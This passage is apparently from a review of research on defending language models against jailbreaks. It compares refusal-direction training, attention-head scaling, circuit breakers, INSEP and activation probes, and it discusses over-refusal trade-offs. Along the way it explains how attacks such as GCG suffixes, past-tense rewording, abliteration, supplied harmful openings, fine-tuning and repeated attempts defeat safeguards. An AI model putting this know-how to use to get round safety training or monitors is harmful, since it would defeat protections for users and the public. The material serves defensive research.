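| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| | Plain refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| | R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 |
| | Continuous (CAT) | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
| | Latent | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| | Plain refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
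| | R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| | Continuous (CAT) | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| | Plain refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| | Continuous (CAT) | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 |
| | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

The most informative comparison is between ReFAT and plain refusal training, because both used the same examples and only ReFAT removed the direction. On Llama 3, plain training did not lower GCG's success rate, while ReFAT halved it. The gap was wider on Mistral and Gemma. Removing the direction therefore gave protection that the extra refusals did not. The paper doesn't test removing a random direction, so some of the benefit could come from disturbing the activations in any way.

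ReFAT's results on prompt attacks are mixed compared with those of the other adversarial training methods. It had the lowest attack success rate under PAIR on all three models and under GCG on two. On Llama 3, continuous and latent training did better against GCG, though the gap between 13.3% and 11.8% is only about six requests in 400. R2D2 did slightly better against AutoDAN on Mistral, and continuous training did slightly better against the human-written templates on Gemma.

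ReFAT's widest lead is in the last column, where it beat the next-best method by 23 to 26 points on every model. It was the only method that trained against the disturbance in that column, so it should lead there if its training worked at all. This lead is weak evidence of how well ReFAT resists attacks that people can carry out by typing.

The comparison also has weaknesses that mostly favour ReFAT. To save computation, the team tested latent training only on Llama 3, using a checkpoint released by Sheshadri and colleagues that had been trained on different data. The team ran R2D2 and continuous training at their default settings, but tried four removal probabilities and four sets of layers for ReFAT. R2D2 has no Gemma results because it ran into memory problems and instability. On Llama 3, ReFAT also did worst of the five trained versions when there was no attack, giving harmful answers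 to 7.6% of plain requests, compared with 3.3% for latent training.

The saving in compute is much clearer. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. ReFAT takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, because recalculating the direction uses 64 extra prompts every four steps, which averages 16 per step, or half the batch of 32. Continuous and latent training take 11 of each, and R2D2 takes 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes. Yu and colleagues say that R2D2 takes 1,700 times as many total passes as ReFAT, but that is the ratio of forward passes alone. Counting both kinds, R2D2 takes about 1,000 times as many passes as ReFAT, and continuous and latent training each take about 9 times as many.

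ReFAT made the models only slightly less useful. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 65.9 to 65.2, while the share of XSTest's harmless requests it answered rose from 97.2% to 97.6%. Mistral's XSTest figure fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same as after plain refusal training and better than after R2D2 (80.0%). The XSTest figures are probably a little too high, since the 150 dangerous-sounding requests in the training data also came from XSTest.

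Yu and colleagues examined some of the GCG attacks that still worked on the trained Llama 3. Several made the model answer in another language, such as Italian, or in a colloquial dialect of English. The researchers had calculated the refusal direction from requests in standard English, and they suggest that a more varied set would help. If they are right, ReFAT also has a coverage problem, but in the prompts that define the direction rather than in a list of attacks.

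### A fixed direction, removed at random

DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues introduced, also trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction. It differs from ReFAT in three ways:

- It calculates one direction before training and keeps it.
- It removes the direction at random places. Each layer has a 50% chance of selection, and within a selected layer so does each token, including the tokens of the answer.
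- It also trains on answers that begin with 20 to 25 harmful tokens and then turn into a refusal, following Qi and colleagues.

Each token therefore has a 25% chance of losing the direction at any one layer. In a model with 32 layers, the chance that a token keeps the direction at every layer is 0.75³², or about 1 in 10,000. But later layers can often restore the direction, and the training is supposed to teach the model to do this. Removing the direction at every layer and token would make this impossible. With that setting, Llama 3 refused 49.5% of harmless requests in an over-refusal test, compared with 28.5% at the 50% setting.

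The paper tests each half of the method separately on Llama-3-8B. All the attack figures are success rates in per cent.

| Added training | GCG | CodeAttack | Harmful opening supplied | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 92.5 |
| Plain refusal training | 62.0 | 58.8 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Harmful openings only | 50.0 | 46.7 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| Direction removal only | 50.0 | 5.2 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
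| Both (DeepRefusal) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both, with recalculated directions | 14.0 | 7.5 | 76.2 | 75.8 |

Each part of the training stops the attack it imitates. Either part alone left GCG working on half of the requests, but the two together almost stopped it. This fits the earlier evidence that a GCG suffix both suppresses the refusal signal and gets the model to open with agreement. The training also helped against CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, even though that attack resembles neither part. Direction removal accounted for most of the protection against it.

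The last row counts against ReFAT. When Xie and colleagues recalculated the directions during training, as ReFAT does, removing the direction afterwards still broke 75.8% of refusals. They found that the recalculated directions were unstable and often stopped controlling refusal. Yet Yu and colleagues reported only 10.4% for ReFAT on the same base model. A weaker attack may explain some of the difference, since Yu and colleagues' version broke 53.3% of refusals on the untrained model, while Xie and colleagues' broke 92.5%. The variant in the last row also lost nearly all its protection against supplied openings, although it should have had the same training on them, so something besides the direction may have gone wrong.

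DeepRefusal was less successful against CodeAttack on Mistral-7B, reducing the attack's success rate only from 86.5% to 73.5%. On Llama-2-7B, removing the original model's refusal direction from the trained model had no effect. But removing a direction recalculated on the trained model broke 36.9% of refusals, a weakness that a test using only the original direction would have missed.

The protection extended to some other directions. On Llama 3, the team also removed two directions built with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, one perpendicular to the usual refusal direction and one representationally independent of it. Removing each one had broken 90.6% and 46.8% of refusals respectively before training, but broke none afterwards. DeepRefusal also reduced harmful answers to requests translated into French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, with rates below 1% for every language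 on Llama 3. These were plain translations, whereas the prompts that beat ReFAT used an adversarial suffix to change the language of the reply.

Llama 3 lost more usefulness than its MMLU score indicates. MMLU fell by only 0.2 points, but MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Plain refusal training on the same data accounts for about two thirds of the MT-Bench drop. Over-refusal was 29.0%, compared with 20.0% for training on harmful openings alone. The paper doesn't report over-refusal for the original model, so its claim that over-refusal did not rise significantly is hard to check.

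### Turning down the heads behind one jailbreak

ReFAT and DeepRefusal protect a signal that many attacks suppress. ASGuard (Activation-Scaling Guard) starts earlier in the model's computation, with the attention heads behind a single attack. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) chose the past-tense jailbreak, which turns a request for instructions into a question about how people used to do something. This attack worked on 42% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B.

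To find the heads, the team reworded 100 harmful requests from the present tense to the past and separated the cases where the model refused the first version but answered the second from those where it refused both. They built circuits for each group with a form of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over 100 points between the two runs, which makes the estimates rely less on the assumption that the loss changes linearly. They kept only the heads that appeared in the circuits for successful jailbreaks, which left 11 of Llama's 1,024.

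Setting those heads to zero reduced the attack's success rate to 29%. Removing the same number of random heads changed the rate by only 1 or 2 points. The identified heads therefore contribute to the jailbreak, but most of the attack's success remains without them.

ASGuard therefore adjusts the heads more finely. If H is a head's output, it learns a vector s with one multiplier for each coordinate and replaces the output with

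H′ = H ⊙ s,

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. For example, an output of (2, −1, 4) with multipliers of (0.5, 1, 0) becomes (1, −1, 0). Training adjusts only these multipliers, about 1,400 numbers in all, until the model refuses the past-tense requests. The researchers then freeze the multipliers and fine-tune the rest of the model on refusals. Finally, they take the multipliers away. They hope that a model that learned to refuse while these heads were turned down will not need to rely on them afterwards.

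The team also ran the procedure on ten random heads from outside the circuits, which makes this one of the better-controlled repairs in the literature. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in OR-Bench-Hard that the model refused. The results include plain refusal training with two different proportions of refusals in the training data.

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Past-tense success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
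|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| Identified heads set to zero | 29% | 34.7% | 65.2 |
| Scaling only, identified heads | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3 |
| Scaling only, random heads | 25% | 43.3% | 67.4 |
| Scaling and fine-tuning, identified heads (ASGuard) | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2 |
| Scaling and fine-tuning, random heads | 5% | 89.0% | 68.2 |
| Plain refusal training, 5% refusals | 21% | 50.8% | 67.8 |
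| Plain refusal training, 30% refusals | 3% | 80.3% | 67.7 |

Over-refusal rises almost in step with every fall in attack success, whatever the method, so comparing methods on attack success alone can be misleading. On that measure, scaling the identified heads seems much better than scaling random ones (13% against 25%). The full procedure on random heads gave a lower attack success rate than ASGuard, but it refused 89% of harmless requests.

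A fairer comparison looks at how much over-refusal each method causes at the same level of safety. Linear interpolation between the two versions of plain refusal training gives about 72% over-refusal at 8% attack success. ASGuard's figure is 66.8%, about 5 points lower. Scaling alone does slightly worse than the interpolated line, and fine-tuning with random heads does much worse. Choosing the right heads therefore seems to help, but the repair is far less surgical than Park and colleagues claim. It more than doubles over-refusal, which is a large side effect for stopping one kind of rewording.

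The paper's overall score obscures over-refusal because it averages the fall in attack success with a robustness score in which over-refusal is only one of three parts. On Qwen2.5-7B, ASGuard scored 58.8 and plain refusal training scored 58.7, although the plainly trained model refused 98.5% of the harmless requests. ASGuard raised over-refusal on that model from 12.9% to 70.5%, while reducing the past-tense attack's success rate from 51% to 8%. It worked less well on Gemma-2-9B, where the attack still succeeded 19% of the time.

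Park and colleagues repeated the search on Llama for GCG and for LogiBreak, a jailbreak that rewrites requests as formal logic. They found four attention heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak. Only one of the six had also been found for the past-tense attack, which suggests that these attacks work mostly through different heads.

The model repaired against the past-tense attack resisted the other attacks nearly as well as models repaired specifically for them. GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1% with either the past-tense repair or the repair made for GCG. LogiBreak's fell from 30% to 15% with the past-tense repair and to 13% with its own. The simplest explanation is that the fine-tuning made the model more likely to refuse in general, and that the choice of heads had little effect on this.

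When the team rebuilt the past-tense circuits after the repair, ten of the original 11 heads had dropped out and two others had been added. A linear classifier could still identify the tense of a request from several of the original heads, in some cases slightly better than before, so the repair did not erase what they detect. The researchers think the heads detect the past tense and lead later parts of the network to treat the request as a historical question. This is plausible, but the best head distinguished past from present only 77% of the time, and some of the identified heads did worse than guessing. The tests also appear to use different rewordings of the same 100 requests that were used to find the heads and create the training data.

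### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are often grouped with these methods, but they don't require anyone to find a circuit. The name refers to the electrical device. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced them in 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, and some later papers call the method representation rerouting. Developers choose a few layers and train the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones:

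loss on harmful text = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)),

loss on harmless text = ‖h_new − h_old‖.

Suppose the original model has activations of (3, 1) on a harmful answer. Moving them to (1, −3) brings their cosine similarity with the original activations to zero, which satisfies the first loss. The second loss keeps activations on harmless text where they were. Because the method acts on the representations that lead to harmful answers, in principle it does not matter which jailbreak produced them.

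The first loss penalizes certain activations without specifying what should replace them. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models often wrote gibberish instead of a refusal. This prevents the harmful answer but gives the user no information, and it makes some safety scores hard to interpret.

Other teams' tests of circuit breakers have given very uneven results. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3, circuit breakers stopped GCG completely and cut the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening to 0.6%, but CodeAttack still worked 45.7% of the time. Removing a refusal direction from the trained model succeeded 1.2% of the time when the direction was calculated from that model, and 48.0% when it was calculated from the original model. The second result shows that the trained model still depended on something close to its old refusal direction, which the usual calculation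 no longer found.

The same paper reports that circuit breakers badly damaged Llama 3's ability to solve school maths problems, but this result is probably a copying error. Llama 3's maths and MMLU scores are identical to Mistral's in the same table, so they are not good evidence of damage.

In Park and colleagues' tests, the method's effect depended heavily on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the past-tense jailbreak's success to zero but raised over-refusal to 84.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell only from 51% to 47%, and over-refusal hardly changed. The team adjusted the settings for each model but may not have found good ones for Qwen.

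### When users can edit the weights

All these repairs change a model's weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can change them again. Many people already use free tools to remove the refusal direction, a practice known as abliteration.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, propose a defence that makes this direction hard to estimate. If activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along it, comparing their averages should reveal little. For each layer, INSEP therefore measures

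d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the activations along the difference-in-means direction. If the means are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.25, d is 4 / 0.5 = 8. Halving every activation leaves d unchanged, so the model can't lower it by simply shrinking its activations.

Training reduces d while preserving the original model's behaviour. At each step, a search starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and picks the 64 of each that are easiest to separate. The loss combines d on these prompts with three behavioural terms, which reward the model for repeating its earlier refusals, repeating its earlier helpful answers, and refusing after a supplied harmful opening. The refusals must then depend on something other than the direction an attacker would estimate.

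On Llama-3.2-1B, the training worked as intended. Before training, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one along the estimated direction 99.7% of the time, and afterwards 48.8%, which is no better than chance. But a better linear classifier could still separate the two groups almost perfectly, so the model had not lost the information that distinguishes them. Removing the direction this classifier used did not break refusal either, so the model's refusals apparently did not depend on the information along that direction.

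Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, retraining every defence themselves. The table shows the average harmfulness of the models' answers under attack, from 0 to 1, for some of the defences. The first four attacks in the table edit the model's weights.

| Defence | Direction removed | Removed, harmless average kept | Several directions removed | Automated search for the best edit | Harmful opening supplied | Average |
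|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.499 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.083 |
| Latent training | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.225 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.308 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.586 |

Low harm can also come from a broken model, so the researchers multiplied safety by measures of usefulness:

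score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU).

Directness is the share of answers that address the question. INSEP's average score was 0.799, compared with 0.563 for circuit breakers and 0.469 for no defence. Taking the minimum is sensible because a ranking by harm alone would have put latent training first on one model, where it reduced harm to 0.003 but made the model refuse 86% of harmless requests.

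Models retrained with ReFAT were more vulnerable to direction removal than the originals, although resisting it was ReFAT's greatest strength in Yu and colleagues' tests. Its published settings may not suit these other models. The retrained models were also more vulnerable to supplied openings, which suggests that the retraining weakened refusal more broadly. Even so, this result and Xie and colleagues' make the 10.4% figure for Llama 3 look optimistic.

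A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tests how much INSEP gains from targeting the refusal direction. When that direction was removed, the harm score was 0.430 for the model trained with only the behavioural terms and randomly chosen prompts, and 0.052 for the model trained with the full method. The undefended model scored 0.801 in the main benchmark, so training on behaviour accounts for roughly half of the improvement and targeting the direction for the rest. This is fairly strong evidence that knowing the location helped against weight editing. It doesn't show whether it helps against jailbreak prompts, because the benchmark includes no prompt attacks apart from supplied openings, which INSEP trains on.

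INSEP's advantage also depends on which token the attacker chooses, because the main version protects only the last token of the prompt. When attackers could choose any of the last five tokens, and the layer as well, worst-case harm on Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.328. Training on all five positions lowered this to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps. Most of the attacks estimated the direction from the same public benchmarks that supplied INSEP's training prompts, though an attacker using a different set did no better on the one small model tested. The researchers did not test an attack that optimises a new direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method could.

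Attackers can also avoid the refusal direction by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, harm was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. No other defence beat INSEP by more than about 0.01, and several did worse than the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark because it hardly distinguished one defence from another. This may be the paper's most important result for a developer about to publish a model's weights, since INSEP makes the quickest edit much harder but does almost nothing against brief fine-tuning.

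## Reading activations to detect jailbreaks

A developer who hosts a model can monitor its activations instead of changing its weights. Jailbreaks often suppress refusal without removing the internal signs that a request is harmful, so a detector could use those signs to block the request. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from their harmfulness direction. It performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard, a classifier trained for the task.

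Detecting jailbreaks requires less from interpretability than repairing the model, because a detector only needs activations that reliably correlate with jailbreaks, while a repair has to change a cause of the harmful answer. Like other filters, though, a detector does little to protect a model with published weights.

### Probes and text classifiers

The simplest activation detector is a linear probe, which turns an activation vector h into a probability that the text is harmful:

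p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1, then z is 1 and p is about 0.73. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks any request with p above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

A text classifier is a separate language model that processes the prompt or answer from scratch. A probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a probe that covers all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

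A text classifier can protect any model, whereas a probe works only on models whose activations the developer can access. The developer can also keep the classifier when the model changes. A newly pretrained model would probably need a new probe, since Chang and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs represent refusal along nearly unrelated directions.

### A detector built from the refusal direction

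Yin and colleagues, who identified the compromised and persistent heads, also built a detector that needs no trained weights. It examines the model's state at the end of the prompt, in four steps:

1. Measure how far each component's output extends along the refusal direction.
2. Subtract the component's average on harmless requests and divide by its standard deviation on them. A score of 5, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, becomes 2.
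3. Keep the components whose scores on harmful and harmless requests overlap by less than 0.3.
4. Average the m highest of the remaining scores, and flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold.

The paper calls the method training-free, although the researchers still used labelled prompts to choose m and the threshold.

They tested it on ten datasets with about 25,500 prompts in total. Seven contain mostly plain requests and conversations, and three (SALAD-Bench, WildJailbreak and an attacked version of HarmBench) contain jailbreaks. The measure is macro-F1. For one class, such as harmful prompts,

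F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct flags, FP false alarms and FN misses. Macro-F1 averages this figure with the same figure for harmless prompts, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares the detector with the model's own refusals and with WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier.

| Method | All ten datasets | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak | HarmBench, attacked | ToxicChat |
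|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B's own refusals | 0.797 | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.864 | 0.584 |
| Detector on Llama-3-8B | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.880 | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.707 |

The detector's small overall lead over WildGuard comes from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations that makes up a fifth of the prompts. Without ToxicChat, WildGuard would be ahead, and it did better on all three jailbreak sets. The detector was also much weaker on Llama-2-7B, where it scored 0.752 overall.

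Comparing the detector with the model's own refusals gives better evidence that a trace of harm survives. On Gemma-2-2B, the detector scored 0.853 overall and 0.976 on SALAD-Bench, while the model's refusals scored 0.470 and 0.270. The size of the SALAD-Bench gap is a little suspicious, though. Half the prompts in that set are harmless, so a model that never refused would score 0.333. A score of 0.270 means Gemma refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, which successful jailbreaks alone can't explain.

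These results support the head analysis only indirectly. In the Llama 3 analysis, 38 heads changed markedly under attack, whereas the detector averages the top 875 of 1,055 candidates. The candidates outnumber the model's 1,024 attention heads, so they must include something besides the heads the paper describes. The detector's success shows that many parts of the model carry a usable signal, but not that the persistent heads sustain it. A more direct test would compare a detector built only from the persistent heads with one built from the same number of other heads.

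Yin and colleagues also traced the detector's score to individual words in a role-play prompt that asked for a film script. Words naming the film and the script raised the score on all three models, while the effect of the role-play wording varied. At least in this case, the detector was responding to the request and not just the style of the attack.

The paper's claim of strong adversarial robustness needs qualifying, because its three jailbreak sets contain existing attacks that were not designed to evade this detector. False alarms are a more immediate problem, since the detector flagged 58% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. That was still better than Llama 3 itself, which refused 67% of them, and two other training-free methods, which flagged 71% and 95%.

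False alarms matter even more in real traffic, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones.

### Harmful topics and harmful requests

Some false alarms occur because a detector responds to a dangerous topic regardless of the user's purpose. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested this with 70 pairs of requests. Each pair shared a topic, but one request asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. Schwarz built a difference-in-means probe for each of five open models, using AdvBench requests and ordinary instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

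On broad test data, the probes' AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, was at least 0.996. On the matched pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their thresholds, the probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones. False alarms stayed low on XSTest, so a developer who relied on that standard test would have missed the problem.

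The training examples seem to be the main cause. Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction on all three models tested. Simple classifiers that used only the words of the request also did worse on the matched pairs, so the weakness isn't specific to activations. This is a single-author study of open models, two of which already had modified refusals, but it suggests developers need difficult harmless examples from the same field as the attacks.

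### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic began with text classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate training examples from them. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model writes them. This method required no knowledge of the protected model's internals.

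The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted an attack that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human testers did not attack this version, so the red-team result and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

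Later testing found attacks that got through because each classifier saw only half of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to a classifier that sees the prompt and the answer together, and then looked for cheaper ways to run it. In their final system, a linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the text classifier. The decision on those depends on a weighted sum of the two scores:

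z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
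| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves compute. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent only about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking. The paper contrasts the probe design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for an older design in 2025, but that older design refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison. The design with two text classifiers refused even less than the one with the probe. In a separate test, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

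The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if attempts were independent. No tester answered all eight questions in sufficient detail, but that was also true of the design with two text classifiers, and experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

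Two results still suggest that the probe adds protection. On recorded jailbreak attempts, scores from the probe and a text classifier agreed less than scores from two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind studied requests to carry out cyber attacks, where false alarms are harder to avoid because the requests can closely resemble ordinary security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect harmful prompts before the model answers. They set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The table shows error rates in per cent for the plain linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5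 Flash prompted to act as a text classifier.

| Detector | Harmless coding requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Text classifier | 0.3 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

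The plain probe averages its score over every token, so a short harmful request in a long prompt barely affects the result. If 100 tokens score 5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The selected probe calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Taking the highest average risks false alarms, because a long harmless prompt gives the probe many chances to raise one. Another variant, which also took a maximum, flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

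The selected probe made about as few errors overall as the text classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the text classifier only when a probe was uncertain had a lower error rate than using it on everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google used these findings when it added probes to Gemini. The false-alarm rates come from chosen test sets in one difficult subject, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05% rate on all traffic.

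Ordinary use can also disturb activations. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typing error causes a large shift in activations at the mistyped token, even though the model still largely interprets the request correctly. The shift fades quickly over the following tokens. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that small numerical differences between hardware settings did not harm probes that read the prompt.

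Attackers can optimise inputs against these detectors too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 blocked none of the resulting prompts.

### How much interpretability the detectors needed

Yin and colleagues' detector depends on a refusal direction and on splitting the model's activations into the contributions of separate components. The production probes' developers needed to know only that activations contain readable information about harm, not which heads or circuits produce it. Anthropic's probe worked best when it read every layer, missing about 1.4% of recorded jailbreaks. Google chose its design by testing many alternatives. An automated search through about 2,500 designs produced a probe roughly as good as the researchers' own.

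These probes therefore give little support to the idea that a defence must target a precise location inside the model. Understanding the mechanism may be more useful for predicting which attacks a detector will miss, such as persuasive rewordings that lower the harmfulness signal itself.

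## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt

Most defence results so far come from tests against attacks that weren't designed to defeat the defence. Under the fourth premise, a repair must also survive an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and looks for a way around it. Suppose 1,000 prompts break a model and a benchmark contains 50 of them. A developer who blocks only those 50 lowers the measured attack success rate from 100% to zero, but the other 950 prompts still work.

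### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers have made this mistake many times when defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Nasr and colleagues report that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated defences published at leading conferences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images.

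In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described one reason for such failures, which they called "obfuscated gradients". If a defence makes the gradient uninformative, an attack that follows the gradient fails, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. GCG follows a gradient, so a repair that changes a model's internals could stop GCG in this way and still leave the model open to a search that needs no gradient.

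Adversarial training did better, but Nasr's team holds that it has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimised during training, against the model as it changes. Image classifiers trained on weak or precomputed perturbations soon failed against new ones. The evidence comes from image models, and the robustness covers only the kinds of attack that the training searched over. R2D2, which trained against GCG suffixes in this way, likewise resisted GCG far better than persuasive paraphrases.

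Against image models, algorithms that need little compute find better attacks than any human. Against language models, automated searches are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often succeed where the searches fail. On a selection of defences, the team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in a red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favours the people, because only one of the more than 500 participants had to succeed, but testing a language model's defence only against algorithms clearly leaves out the strongest attackers.

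### What the attacker knows, sees and can spend

A robustness claim means little unless it specifies the attacker. Security researchers normally assume the attacker knows the design of the defence, so that the test doesn't depend on a secret that might leak. MELON, for example, is a defence against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads. It relies partly on a prompt the attacker isn't supposed to know. Nasr's team beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

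An attacker may have access to the model's weights and activations, only to its output probabilities, or only to its text. A developer who publishes the weights has to assume that attackers will use them and the activations. For a hosted model, text-only access is usually more realistic, but some adaptive tests give the attacker more. When Nasr's team attacked stand-alone detectors, for example, the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a company could hide.

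The team also assumed a large computing budget, because it wanted to know whether each defence could fail and not how much effort that takes. In its view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in 24 hours is not secure in the way that cryptography is. A developer still has reason to care about the effort, since a costly attack will have fewer users. *TRACE* (2026) measures it as

cost per success = average effort per request / ASR,

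and divides the cost on the defended model by the cost on the undefended one. If an attacker spends 10 queries per request and succeeds on 50%, each success costs 20 queries. If a defence raises the spending to 80 queries and lowers success to 10%, each success costs 800, and the ratio is 40. A weak attack will produce a flattering ratio, so the measure is only as good as the attacker.

### Repeated attempts

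An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A defence that blocks 99% of attempts may therefore offer little protection against someone who can make 100.

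Real attempts are not independent in this way, mainly because some requests succeed more often than others. Suppose one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do. The average is again 1%, but after 100 attempts at each, the attacker has broken only that one request. Luo and Han found a similar pattern in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* when they sent 100 plain harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4 up to 80 times each. About 3.5% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would break 94 of the requests, but the researchers broke only nine. Those nine must have succeeded on about 39% of attempts on average. Some of them may not be failures of the model, because the researchers suspect that newer safety policies permit a few of the requests in their test set.

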